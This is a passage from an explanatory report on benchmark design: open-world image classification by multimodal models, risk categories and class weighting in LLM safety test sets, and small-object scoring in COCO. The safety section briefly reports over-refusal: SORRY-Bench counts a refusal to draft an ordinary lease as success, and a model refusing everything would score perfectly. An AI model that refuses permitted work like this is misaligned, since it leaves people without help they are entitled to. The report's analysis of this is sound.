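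*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 models without a tree, using four other measures. The first is whether the label appears word for word in the answer. For the second, the language model Llama 3.2 judges whether the answer fits the label. The third is how close the whole answer is in meaning to the label, and the fourth is how close the best-matching part of the answer is.

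The results were furthest apart on photographs of cars and aircraft, where the labels name specific models. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.0% on word-for-word matching and 76.7% with the Llama judge. Of the 13 models, it had the highest judge score and the lowest score on the fourth measure. Conti and colleagues interpret this kind of mismatch as a sign of correct but generic answers. The judge tended to accept such answers. For a picture of caprese salad, for example, it accepted "food" but rejected "creamy sauce".

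In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) instead asked a judge to sort answers into six categories: wrong, a refusal to answer, generic ("dog" for a samoyed), less specific than the label ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), as specific as the label, or more specific. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an ordinary prompt and with one that asked for a specific answer.

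| Share of answers | Flowers, food, pets: ordinary prompt | Flowers, food, pets: "be specific" | Cars, aircraft: ordinary prompt | Cars, aircraft: "be specific" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 39.4% | 22.4% | 74.5% | 45.6% |
| At least as specific as the label | 39.5% | 51.2% | 4.0% | 12.8% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 16.8% | 8.1% | 11.0% |

The model made fewer mistakes on cars and aircraft than on flowers, food and pets, even though the car and aircraft labels were finer, probably because "car" is very unlikely to be wrong for a picture of a car. When asked for more detail, the model gave more useful answers but was wrong more often.

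Angheben and colleagues calculate an overall score as the harmonic mean of correctness and specificity. Correctness is the share of answers that are not wrong. Specificity is the average level of detail in those answers, scored as 0.25 for a refusal, 0.5 for a generic answer, 0.75 for a less specific one and 1 for the rest. A system that could only tell cars from aircraft would have a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, for an overall score of 0.67. Of the off-the-shelf systems they tested on these two datasets, only Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher, with 0.69.

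They also collected 64 answers per photograph from the model and kept the best one. On flowers, food and pets, 74% of these best answers were at least as specific as the label. They conclude that the model has more detailed knowledge than its single answers show. This is plausible, but picking the best answer requires knowing the label, so some of the 74% must be lucky guesses.

The scoring rule matters even more when developers use it to train a model. Angheben and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by rewarding it only for answers at least as specific as the label. Its share of wrong answers on flowers, food and pets rose from 15.4% to 21.5%. They then rewarded any correct answer that was as specific as the best of the model's ten attempts on the same photograph. The share of wrong answers stayed at about 15%, and 69% of all answers were at least as specific as the label, compared with 57%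 under the first reward. On cars and aircraft, however, this version was still wrong more often than the original model (14.5% versus 8.1%).

### Three ways to test the same models

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, published in March 2026, measures how much the test format affects scores on ImageNet. In the open-world protocol, a model names the main object as specifically as it can without seeing a list of classes. A text encoder, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, then finds the closest of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. In the closed-world protocol, the model sees all 1,000 names and must pick one, and an answer that isn't on the list counts as wrong. A variant maps unlisted answers to the closest listed name instead. In the multiple-choice protocol, the model chooses between four options.

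The researchers ran the open-world and closed-world protocols on 31,250 photographs. These are the accuracies under the original labels:

| Model | Closed-world | Closed-world with mapping | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

LLaVA-OneVision is more than 20 points behind InternVL3.5 in the closed-world protocol and almost 3 points ahead in the open-world one. About 27% of LLaVA-OneVision's closed-world answers were not on the list of class names. More than a third of these were part of a listed name, as "bridge" is part of "suspension bridge", so many were probably right but too general. Qwen3-VL gave an answer that was too specific, "Brooklyn bridge", for a photograph labelled "suspension bridge". Mapping the unlisted answers to class names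 closes about half of LLaVA-OneVision's 18.6-point gap between protocols. The rest may come from the different prompts, one of which contains 1,000 class names.

Open-world scores also depend on the text encoder and the phrasing of the class names. Qwen3-VL's accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% as these varied. The researchers report each model's result with the encoder that suited it best, which somewhat inflates the open-world figures. GPT-4o received ten photographs per request, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten had the same original label, because it often repeated one answer for the whole group. The researchers therefore mixed the classes at random in the main tests.

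Multiple-choice questions may test only coarse recognition even when the labels are fine. If the three wrong options for a photograph of a terrier are drawn at random from all the other classes, about two thirds of the questions contain no other dog breed, so a model can answer them correctly by recognising only that the photograph shows a dog. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o scored 99.6% with random wrong options and 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. It scored 74.7% on the same photographs when choosing from all 1,000 class names. The researchers put the drop from harder options at 10–15%, but the drops in their full results range from 9 percentage points for GPT-4o to 19 for LLaVA-OneVision.

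The study also scored each language model against corrected labels for 625 classes, using whichever of the open-world and closed-world formats suited the model best. These classes include dog breeds but leave out most other animals that only experts can tell apart. With the corrected labels, PaliGemma 2, a fifth language model, gained 10.8 points and GPT-4o gained 6.0, while EVA-02 lost 0.1. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Each new score includes some automatic credit, because any answer counted as correct for the 4.3% of photographs that show nothing from ImageNet's classes.

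The five language models still took the last five places among the 13 models. Higher in the ranking, the largest SigLIP 2 model rose from fifth to third, and EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth. But on the 1,894 photographs with a single valid label that differed from the original, InternVL3.5 came first with 39.0%, and EVA-02 came twelfth with 26.8%.

The researchers used 159 photographs of the weasel family with labels from the expert who had found many mistakes in those classes. GPT-4o's closed-world accuracy rose from 64.2% under the original labels to 84.3% under the expert's. EVA-02's accuracy rose less, from 73.6% to 80.5%, so GPT-4o overtook it and classified six more photographs correctly.

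## Risk categories in safety test sets

A typical safety test set for language models consists of requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as a request for help with a phishing email, each assigned to a risk category such as fraud, self-harm or hate speech. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reply refuses or helps. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, which has to name the class of each image, the chatbot never has to name the category. Risk categories still affect scores because they determine which requests the builders collect and how much each kind of request counts.

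The safety papers described below don't compare risk categories with image labels, so the parallels between the two are analogies that those papers haven't tested.

### How SORRY-Bench got its 44 classes

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) started from ten earlier test sets whose categories were hard to compare. Several had one broad class for illegal activities, while another had separate classes for theft, tax fraud and illegal drug use. Only a few included legal advice or political campaigning.

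The researchers pooled the category lists and split vague entries such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones such as "fraud" and "animal-related crimes". GPT-4 then sorted the requests from the earlier sets into the new classes, using an "others" class for requests that didn't fit or that it was unsure about. Four of the researchers read everything in "others" and decided whether to add a class or split an existing one. They repeated the sorting and review until all four agreed that the scheme needed no more changes. The final scheme had 44 classes in four domains.

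The sorting also showed that the earlier sets were uneven. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were common among the 3,656 requests, while self-harm, crimes against animals and violations of privacy were rare. Xie and colleagues report over three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm in their abstract, but nearly three times as many in their introduction. Both figures depend on how GPT-4 sorted the requests.

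The new set has ten requests for each class, 440 in all. Nine people took about five classes each, picking and editing requests from the earlier sets and writing new ones where there weren't enough. Only 26 of the final requests are identical to earlier ones.

Each request has one class, though some would fit several. A request for instructions on breaking into a house and stealing passwords from a laptop counts as a property crime, but it could also count as hacking. A request for a virus that kills plants and animals is under environmental crimes, but it could also fit the class for biological weapons.

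### Refusals by category

Xie and colleagues measured the fulfilment rate, the share of requests a model helped with, for 56 models from 2024 or earlier. The rate was below 10% for Claude-2 and Gemini-1.5, 30% for GPT-4o and 67% for one version of Mistral-7B.

The models most often refused requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, with average fulfilment rates of 9% to 11%. Most models gave legal advice freely. In 41 of the 44 classes, at least one model refused all ten requests, so a low fulfilment rate was achievable in nearly every class.

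Breaking the results down by risk category also shows differences between models with similar totals. Claude-2.1 refused almost every request related to hate speech or crime. Gemini-1.5-Flash was the only model to refuse every request in the advice domain, which covers medicine, finance, law, government decisions and dangerous machinery.

Fine-grained classes can also reveal differences in policy. GPT-4o helped with most requests for advice on adult topics but refused all ten requests for sexually explicit content. Xie and colleagues link this difference to the guidelines OpenAI published in May 2024, which allowed such advice but ruled out explicit content. A single class for sexual content would have hidden the difference by combining both results into a middling refusal rate.

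### Twelve hazards or 314 risks

Other test sets divide harmful requests differently. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark by MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, with 12 hazard categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. In *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a group of AI agents merged existing category schemes and built a test set, SafetyFlowBench, in four days.

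| Test set | Levels of the scheme, from coarse to fine | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 4 domains, 44 classes | 440 |
| AILuminate v1.0 | 3 groups, 12 hazards | 12,000 in the official set |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories | 5,694 |
| SafetyFlowBench | 7 dimensions, 51 categories, 265 subcategories | 23,446 |

The weight of a subject can differ greatly between test sets. Suicide and self-harm is one of 12 equally weighted hazards in AILuminate, so it makes up 8.3% of the overall score. In SORRY-Bench, self-harm is one of 44 equally weighted classes, or 2.3%. AILuminate puts theft, fraud, money laundering and hacking into one hazard, "nonviolent crimes", which SORRY-Bench covers with at least five classes.

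Zeng and colleagues compared three earlier test sets with the 45 third-level categories in their own scheme. HarmBench, which has seven categories of its own, covered 12 of the 45. SALAD-Bench, a combination of eight older sets, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decisions about people, such as whether someone should get a loan, although regulations in the EU, the US and China all mention them. These figures show real gaps, but they depend on which scheme is used for the comparison, since any scheme covers 100% of its own categories.

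Different test sets can rank models differently. Xie and colleagues compared published scores and found broadly similar trends, with some large exceptions. On SORRY-Bench, Vicuna-13B fulfilled 32% of requests and Mistral-7B fulfilled 67%. On SALAD-Bench, Vicuna gave unsafe answers 54% of the time and Mistral 20%. The choice of categories may have contributed to this reversal, but the two tests also differ in their prompts, settings and definitions of an unsafe answer. Xie and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the scores directly.

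### Attempts to merge the schemes

Most of the evidence on how well the schemes agree comes from people who tried to combine them. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 safety filters to a single scheme, but the categories often don't match one to one. Amazon's filter separates hate from insults, for example, while Microsoft's "hate" covers both.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges the categories of nine datasets into 15. Translating the old labels directly caused mismatches and noise, so the researchers had three language models relabel the whole collection. In the first phase, they accepted an item's labels only if all three models agreed on whether it was unsafe and which categories it violated. This settled 20,133 items and left the rest for a second phase.

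There doesn't seem to be a natural number of categories. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, grouped prompts from five datasets by meaning and settled on six clusters. One dataset concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. But typical prompts were over 700 characters long in two datasets and under 140 in the other three, so the clusters may partly reflect how people wrote the prompts. *PsychoSafe* (2026) applies a similar method to the category names of many datasets and aims for 15 to 20 clusters, a target based on the size of earlier schemes.

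MLCommons reviewed more than 25 risk category schemes and made its own because none of them fitted its benchmark's scope, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). *SalamahBench* (2026) describes the MLCommons scheme as a reference point for several leading AI laboratories, but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions.

### Do finer categories predict behaviour?

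Dividing a risk category more finely is useful if models behave differently across the subcategories. Zeng and colleagues found such differences. Models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many wrote it about gender, occupation or genetic information. In the self-injury category, they refused requests about suicide or eating disorders more often than requests about cutting.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally on HarmBench results from 81 models. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that uses a test-taker's ability and an item's properties to predict whether the test-taker will pass the item. If models have a single general tendency to refuse harmful requests, one ability number per model should be enough for these predictions.

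The researchers held back a fifth of the results and measured each version's error in predicting them. Guessing 50% every time would give an error of 0.69. The best version with one number per model had an error of 0.322. With three numbers per model, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, the error was 0.258. With seven, one for each of HarmBench's subject categories, it was 0.255.

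Dividing the requests into three groups by form worked almost as well as dividing them into seven by subject. Both versions put copyright in a separate group, and some of the improvement may come from that separation alone. Copyright also has a large effect on the overall score because it accounts for 100 of the 398 requests in the analysis. A model that refused everything except copyright requests would score 75%.

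### What ten requests can show

The argument for equal class sizes is that results on a large class can otherwise obscure results on a small one. *HoloAegis* (2026) counts 79,500 items labelled as violence and 1,700 labelled as child abuse in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. A model's failures on child abuse would barely change an average over all items. Xie and colleagues argue that failures in rare categories can be just as harmful as failures in common ones, so they gave every class the same number of requests.

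Ten requests say little about a class, however. If a model helps with a share p of all requests of some kind, the chance that it refuses ten random ones is (1 − p)^10. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 26%. A model with no failures in ten requests could therefore have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at the usual one-sided 95% level. The same calculation for other class sizes gives these limits:

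| Test set | Requests per finest class | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSafe | 1 | 95% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | about 6, before rewording | 39% |
| SORRY-Bench | 10 | 26% |
| SafetyFlowBench | 88 on average | 3.3% |
| AILuminate v1.0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per category, but it appears to contain each basic prompt in three wordings, which provide less information than three different requests would. DriveSafe, a test of driving assistants by Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026), has 129 risk types with one prompt each. Kumar and colleagues sensibly report refusal rates only for its four broad domains. Even those rates may be based on few prompts, since all six rates for societal risks are multiples of one seventh.

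Chance can also make classes look different when the model treats them all the same. A model with a 10% chance of fulfilling each request, whatever its class, would on average fulfil none of the requests in about 15 of SORRY-Bench's 44 classes and at least 30% of them in about three. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model had a few specific weaknesses.

Testing more models doesn't make up for having few requests in a category. The average for harassment is based on 560 replies, but they are all replies to the same ten requests, and one person may have collected all ten. The overall score is much more reliable because it uses all 440 requests. GPT-4o's overall score of 30% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points from the sampling of requests.

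### Equal classes, unequal domains

Equal class sizes also give the most weight to the categories that the builders divided into the most classes, as with ImageNet's dog breeds. SORRY-Bench's four domains, for example, contain 5, 19, 15 and 5 classes.

| Domain | Classes | Weight if classes count equally | Weight if domains count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech generation | 5 | 11.4% | 25% |
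| Assistance with crimes or torts | 19 | 43.2% | 25% |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | 34.1% | 25% |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 11.4% | 25% |

Weighting classes equally instead of domains can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose model A helps with 60% of the advice requests and refuses everything else, while model B refuses all advice requests and helps with 10% of the rest. With equal classes, A looks safer because its fulfilment rate is 6.8%, compared with 8.9% for B. With equal domains, the rates are 15% for A and 7.5% for B, so B looks safer.

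Weighting domains equally isn't obviously fairer, since how to divide prompts into domains is also a choice. Zhu and colleagues average the seven dimensions of SafetyFlowBench, which range from 1,069 prompts on child and sexual safety to 7,552 on toxicity. A prompt on child and sexual safety therefore counts about seven times as much as one on toxicity. Defamation appears under two dimensions, once for individuals and once for companies and other organisations, so it enters the average twice.

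An average can also hide a serious weakness, whatever the class sizes. AILuminate grades a system by its share of responses that break the rules, relative to a reference system. If the reference breaks the rules 1% of the time on every hazard, a system that matches it on eleven hazards but breaks the rules 6% of the time on the twelfth has an overall rate of 1.42%. That is less than 1.5 times the reference rate, so the system is graded "Good" overall, although its grade on the twelfth hazard is "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues also publish the grade for each hazard, which would show the weakness.

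### Weighting by severity or by use

Ghosh and colleagues follow the OECD in defining risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. They also say that their hazard categories were not designed to assess the risk of actual harm. A score that did so could take the form

R = Σ f_k · s_k · h_k

where f_k is how often users make requests of class k, s_k is the share that the model fulfils, and h_k is the average harm from one fulfilled request. A safety test measures only s_k. Averaging the classes equally gives the right ranking of models if f_k · h_k is the same for every class, which is very unlikely. In SORRY-Bench, a tweet promoting Christianity and advice on lowering blood pressure belong to classes that count as much as terrorism.

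To weight by severity alone, the builders need an estimate of h_k for each class, and that estimate has to fit everything in the class. SORRY-Bench has a single class for making illegal drugs, guns, bombs, and biological and nuclear weapons, which differ too much in severity for one number to describe. Severity also depends on the reply, since a vague answer helps a criminal less than a working plan does. SORRY-Bench scores replies only as refusal or fulfilment, partly because Xie and colleagues found "actual harmfulness" too ambiguous to grade.

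Weighting categories by use requires a representative sample of real conversations. Ghosh and colleagues consider it almost impossible to use such conversations as test prompts, because of users' privacy and the nature of the requests. An AI company could perhaps count requests by category without publishing them. But the counts would describe only that company's users and would change as people learned what the model refuses. They would also include many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, unless the company could reliably distinguish users' intentions.

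Weighting risk categories only by how often requests occur would make the rarest risks almost irrelevant. Suppose a million conversations contain 1,000 requests for help with fraud and one for help with a biological weapon. Fraud gets 99.9% of the weight. If the weights also account for harm, and one fulfilled weapons request does 100 times as much harm as one fulfilled fraud request, weapons get 9% of the weight. If it does 10,000 times as much, they get 91%. Nobody can estimate that ratio with much confidence, and the ranking of two models could easily depend on it.

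None of the four general test sets compared above weights its overall score by severity or use. Equal class sizes are reasonable when collecting data to compare classes, since anyone can apply other weights later. But a class that gets most of the weight then needs far more than ten requests, or the overall score will depend mostly on those ten. Setting a maximum failure rate for each serious risk may be better, since it avoids weights, but it requires large classes.

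### Which image-label problems recur

Classes overlap in safety test sets much as they do in ImageNet, and a reply can also break several rules at once. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a reply that endorses violence against a racial group, which is hateful and also encourages violent crime. AILuminate handles this in a similar way to multilabel accuracy, by having annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any hazard, without having to say which. Its hazard grades, however, follow the one-label rule, because they count every violation under the hazard of the prompt. For example, if a defamation prompt elicits advice on committing a crime, the defamation grade falls.

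*Aegis2.0* (2025) also describes a dataset in which annotators may choose several harm categories for one item. The item's main category is the one most annotators selected, and a random draw breaks ties.

A wrong category usually matters less than a wrong ImageNet label, which can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Filing a fraud request under financial crimes doesn't change SORRY-Bench's overall score, only the rates for those two classes. A misfiled request matters more in AIR-Bench, because its judge gets different instructions for each category and would apply the wrong ones. The model doesn't have to name a category, so the problem of answers that are true but too general doesn't arise.

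The closest equivalent of a wrong image label is a request that the test wrongly marks for refusal. SORRY-Bench counts drafting a lease for a house in New Jersey as a failure, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also testing for usefulness and excessive refusal. They also suggest that users ignore any classes of request they consider acceptable.

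People also disagree about how to label individual items. Of the 29,048 items that people labelled for *Aegis2.0*, 15,012 were unsafe by majority vote and another 3,840 fell into a middle category, "needs caution". The unsafe share is 52% if that category counts as safe and 65% if it counts as unsafe.

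## Which small objects are annotated, and how size enters the score

Image test sets differ in how they treat very small objects. Some leave them unlabeled, some label them but exclude them from the score, and some score them like any other object. Correctly detecting a distant pedestrian can therefore lower a detector's score, leave it unchanged or raise it. Among the objects that are scored, some formulas penalize the same error more heavily when the object is small, and others give small objects almost no weight.

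### Why ReImageNet stopped labelling every visible object

Volkov and colleagues first asked ReImageNet's annotators to mark every object from an ImageNet class, whatever its size. The annotators marked a minivan and a car wheel in a photograph of a balloon, and a T-shirt and a sock in one of a fountain. Some of these objects spanned only a few dozen pixels, and annotators could recognise them only by zooming in and using the surroundings, since a few pixels at the end of a person's leg, for instance, are probably a sock.

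Under this rule, the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. One annotator might list eight objects and another three, without either being wrong. Volkov and colleagues therefore dropped the rule. Annotators now label the objects that stand out on first viewing, which means at least everything a person notices within five seconds.

The new rule sets no minimum size in pixels. A small red ball on snow would qualify because it stands out, while a larger chair in a dark corner might not. Annotators will disagree about what stands out, but probably less than they disagreed about how long to search. A fixed minimum would be easier to reproduce, but it could exclude small objects that are easy to notice.

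Leaving out tiny objects tends to make a multilabel classification test stricter. ReImageNet's multilabel scoring accepts any valid label, so each extra labelled object gives the model another way to score. Under the first rule, a model that answered "sock" for the picture of the fountain would have got full credit. In object detection, leaving out tiny objects usually makes the test easier because the detector has fewer objects to miss, provided it doesn't lose credit for finding the ones left out.

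### Minimum sizes in other test sets

Driving benchmarks often set the minimum object size as a height in pixels. In KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, the minimum is 40 pixels at the "easy" level and 25 pixels at the two harder levels. Researchers usually report results on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark for people at least 50 pixels tall.

A minimum height in pixels also limits how far away a person can be and still count towards the score. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall appears 1,800/d pixels tall at a distance of d metres. That person is 50 pixels tall at 36 metres and 25 pixels tall at 72 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 36 metres in about 2.6 seconds. With this camera and a 50-pixel minimum, a detector could miss every pedestrian more than 36 metres away without lowering its score. With twice the resolution, the same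 minimum would include people up to 72 metres away.

Other fields use physical units, which don't depend on the resolution. In lung-scan datasets, the minimum nodule diameter is commonly 3 millimetres. Land-cover maps have a minimum mapping unit, the smallest area shown separately. For the European map CORINE, it is 25 hectares. Mapmakers merge smaller areas into their surroundings, so a 10-hectare lake in a forest is labelled as forest. If researchers use such a map as reference labels, every pixel that a model correctly identifies as lake counts as an error.

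The choice of a limit is therefore only half of the decision. The builders must also decide what happens to objects below it:

| Treatment of a small object | If the model finds it | If the model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated and counted | credit | loss of credit |
| Annotated and ignored | no effect | no effect |
| Not annotated | loss of credit | no effect |
| Merged into its surroundings | loss of credit | credit |

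KITTI and Caltech ignore objects below their size limits, as PASCAL VOC does with its "difficult" objects. This is the fairest way to exclude them, because it doesn't reward a model for missing a real object. But someone still has to annotate the objects, so ignoring them saves little work.

### What counts as small

COCO sets no minimum object size for its overall score. It classes an object as small if it covers less than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32), medium if it covers up to 9,216 (96 × 96), and large if it covers more.

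These limits are conventions, and other datasets use different ones. *Transformers in Small Object Detection*, a 2025 survey by Rekavandi, Rashidi and colleagues, mentions datasets in which a small object can cover up to 10% of the image. In a typical COCO photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, that would be 30,720 pixels, more than three times COCO's threshold for a large object. COCO's limit for small objects is about 0.3% of such a photograph.

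Size can also mean either the bounding box or the mask, which is the region that annotators outlined. Rekavandi and colleagues describe COCO's limit in terms of the box, but COCO counts the pixels in the mask. The difference matters for thin objects. A ski lying diagonally across a box of 60 × 60 pixels has a box area of 3,600, which would make it medium. If the ski is 5 pixels wide, it covers only about 420 pixels, so COCO classes it as small.

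Shinya (2022), in *USB*, distinguishes absolute from relative size. For an object w pixels wide and h pixels high, in an image W pixels wide and H pixels high,

absolute size = √(wh)

relative size = √(wh / WH)

Enlarging a photograph to three times its width and height turns a dog of 30 × 30 pixels into one of 90 × 90. Its relative size stays the same, but by COCO's limits the dog changes from small to medium. Absolute size better reflects how much detail a model has to work with, although enlarging a photograph doesn't add any detail.

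Shinya also compared how much relative object size varies within datasets by dividing the 99th percentile by the 1st. The ratio was 89 for COCO, 97 for a set of street scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, and 17 for KITTI. Size depends mainly on distance in street scenes, but in COCO it also depends on the kind of object, so AP for small objects partly measures how well a detector handles things like forks and balls.

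Small objects sometimes differ from large ones in more than size. Shinya's benchmark includes manga (Japanese comics), where artists draw small faces with a few dots and lines. A detector could do badly on these faces because they look different, even if it had enough pixels.

### The mix of sizes in a test set

Detectors generally do much worse on small objects. *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of DyHead, one of the best detectors at the time, which had an AP on COCO of 28.3% for small objects, 50.3% for medium and 57.5% for large.

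One cause is how detectors process images. Many repeatedly reduce the resolution as they extract features, which can erase the weak signal from a small object. Others cut the image into square patches. Rekavandi and colleagues report that one early detector of this kind worked best with patches of 16 × 16 pixels and got worse with larger ones. At that size, an object of 32 × 32 pixels fills only about four patches. Halving the side of each patch would produce four times as many patches. Because the model compares every patch with every other, it would then need about 16 times as many comparisons.

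A test set's mix of object sizes affects the scores. Rijlaarsdam's *The relation between object area and accuracy* suggests that a curve of precision against object size may be a better way to compare detectors than a single AP for the whole dataset.

Mun, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, counted the objects in each of COCO's size ranges for COCO and for PASCAL VOC's segmentation set:

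| Dataset | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 18.2% | 32.8% | 49.0% |
| COCO | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.3% |

Weighting DyHead's three results by these shares gives an AP of about 50% with PASCAL VOC's mix of sizes and 42% with COCO's. This is only a rough illustration, because the AP of a mixed set is not exactly the weighted mean of the APs by size, and the two datasets also differ in their classes. But the 7-point gap, which comes from the mix of sizes alone, is larger than many differences between competing detectors.

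### How COCO's code handles ignored and missing objects

COCO's evaluation code scores each class and size range separately, image by image. The comments in the copy used by EasyCV, an open-source vision library, list ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and four size ranges, one of which covers all sizes. For each combination, the code works as follows:

1. It flags annotated objects outside the size range as ignored. In every range, it also ignores crowd regions, where annotators marked a group of objects without separating them.
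2. It sorts the detections from most to least confident and keeps at most 100.
3. It pairs each detection in turn with the free object that it overlaps most, provided that the IoU reaches the threshold. It uses an ignored object only if no counted object qualifies.
4. A detection paired with a counted object is a true positive. A detection paired with an ignored object is itself ignored.
5. A detection without a partner is a false positive, unless its own area falls outside the size range. In that case, the code ignores it.

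The code in *Precision and Recall missunderstanding*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, shows that recall also leaves out ignored objects. Detecting or missing a large dog therefore has no effect on AP for small objects.

The rules can give odd results near the size limits. Suppose a detected box of 31 × 31 pixels lies inside a square object of 33 × 33 pixels, which counts as medium. Their IoU is 0.88. When the code calculates AP for small objects, it matches the box to the ignored medium object at thresholds up to 0.85, so the box doesn't affect the score. At 0.90 and 0.95 the overlap is too low for a match, and because the box's own area is below 1,024 pixels, it counts as a false positive among the small objects. A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, therefore stores a separate ignore flag for each detection at each threshold.

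Unannotated objects are a bigger problem, because the code has no annotation to ignore. If annotators overlooked a ball of 20 × 20 pixels, a correct box around it matches no annotation and counts as a false positive. This false positive lowers AP for small objects and overall AP, but not AP for medium or large objects.

How much an unmarked object lowers AP depends on how confident the detector is about it. If annotators mark only two of the three apples in a picture and a detector finds all three, its correct detection of the third counts as a false positive. If the detector is least confident about that apple, both marked apples rank ahead of it and AP is 1. If the detector is most confident about it, precision is 1/2 at the first marked apple and 2/3 at the second, and AP drops to 0.58 by the simple formula in the first section.

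In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues inspected thousands of COCO's masks and found apples and doughnuts that annotators had left out, and bananas outlined as a single object. Under COCO's original procedure, annotators were supposed to locate up to ten objects per class in each picture and paint over the rest as a crowd region. When they forgot to paint over the rest, correct detections of those objects could count as false positives.

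In 2024, Singh and colleagues published a corrected version of COCO called COCO-ReM. Its validation set has 40,689 objects, about 11% more than the original's 36,781. Most of the additions came from LVIS, whose annotators had labelled the same photographs more thoroughly. Another 1,056 came from hand-checked predictions by detectors trained on LVIS. Singh and colleagues don't report how many of the additions were small.

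### The cost of being one pixel off

Small objects are also at a disadvantage when the annotations are perfect. If a predicted square has the right size, s pixels on each side, but is d pixels too far right and d pixels too low, then

IoU = (s − d)² / (2s² − (s − d)²)

The denominator subtracts the shared area so that it counts only once. Dividing the numerator and denominator by s² shows that the IoU depends only on d/s, the error as a fraction of the object's size.

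If a predicted box is shifted one pixel horizontally and one pixel vertically from a 10-pixel square, the two boxes share 81 pixels of the 119 they cover together, for an IoU of 0.68. The same shift on a 100-pixel square gives an IoU of 0.96. The larger detection passes all ten of COCO's thresholds, while the smaller one passes only four. Cheng and colleagues report a similar pattern for a 6-pixel shift, with an IoU of 0.325 for a 20-pixel square, 0.566 for a 40-pixel square and 0.718 for a 70-pixel square.

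Solving the formula for d gives the largest error a detector can make at each threshold:

| Side of the square | IoU of at least 0.50 | IoU of at least 0.75 | IoU of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 1.8 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 0.1 pixels |
| 32 pixels | 5.9 pixels | 2.4 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 96 pixels | 17.6 pixels | 7.1 pixels | 1.2 pixels |

At the strictest threshold, a box around an object at the top of COCO's small range must be accurate to less than half a pixel. Human annotators are typically off by several pixels, so the score at this threshold largely reflects chance or shared habits in how annotators and models draw boxes. AP for small objects therefore falls both when a model misses an object and when it places the box slightly wrong. Comparing AP at a threshold of 0.5 with AP over all ten thresholds helps separate these two failures.

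The ImageNet detection challenge lowered the threshold for small objects. For an object of w × h pixels, it required an IoU of

min(0.5, wh / ((w + 10)(h + 10)))

Under this rule, the 20-by-20 box around a 10-pixel object from the first section just passes, even though it has four times the object's area. That is reasonable for testing whether a detector finds a nail, but it would be a poor standard for a robot that has to pick the nail up. For squares larger than about 24 pixels on a side, the ordinary threshold of 0.5 applies.

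### Counting pixels or counting objects

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The usual score is the mean IoU (mIoU). For each class, evaluators calculate one IoU across the whole dataset, comparing the pixels the model assigned to the class with those that belong to it, and then average over the classes.

Large objects dominate the score when IoU is calculated from all of a class's pixels pooled together. For example, a class might have one object of 10,000 pixels and ten objects of 100 pixels each. A model that outlines the large object perfectly and misses the rest has a pooled IoU of 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, but averaging the IoU of each object gives 1/11, or 0.09. A model that outlines the ten small objects perfectly and misses the large one has a pooled IoU of 0.09 and a per-object average of 0.91.

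Like the weighted sum in the first section, pooled IoU weights each object by its share of the total object area, as long as the model doesn't mark any pixels outside the objects. The per-object average weights all objects equally. Pooling is suitable for measuring how much of a region is forest, but it makes little sense for detecting pedestrians from a car, because a distant child shouldn't count less than a nearby adult.

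Mun and colleagues proposed an instance-aware score, IA-mIoU, that gives each object in a class the same weight. For object i of class c, let P_ci be the predicted region and G_ci the true one. With T objects in the class and N classes,

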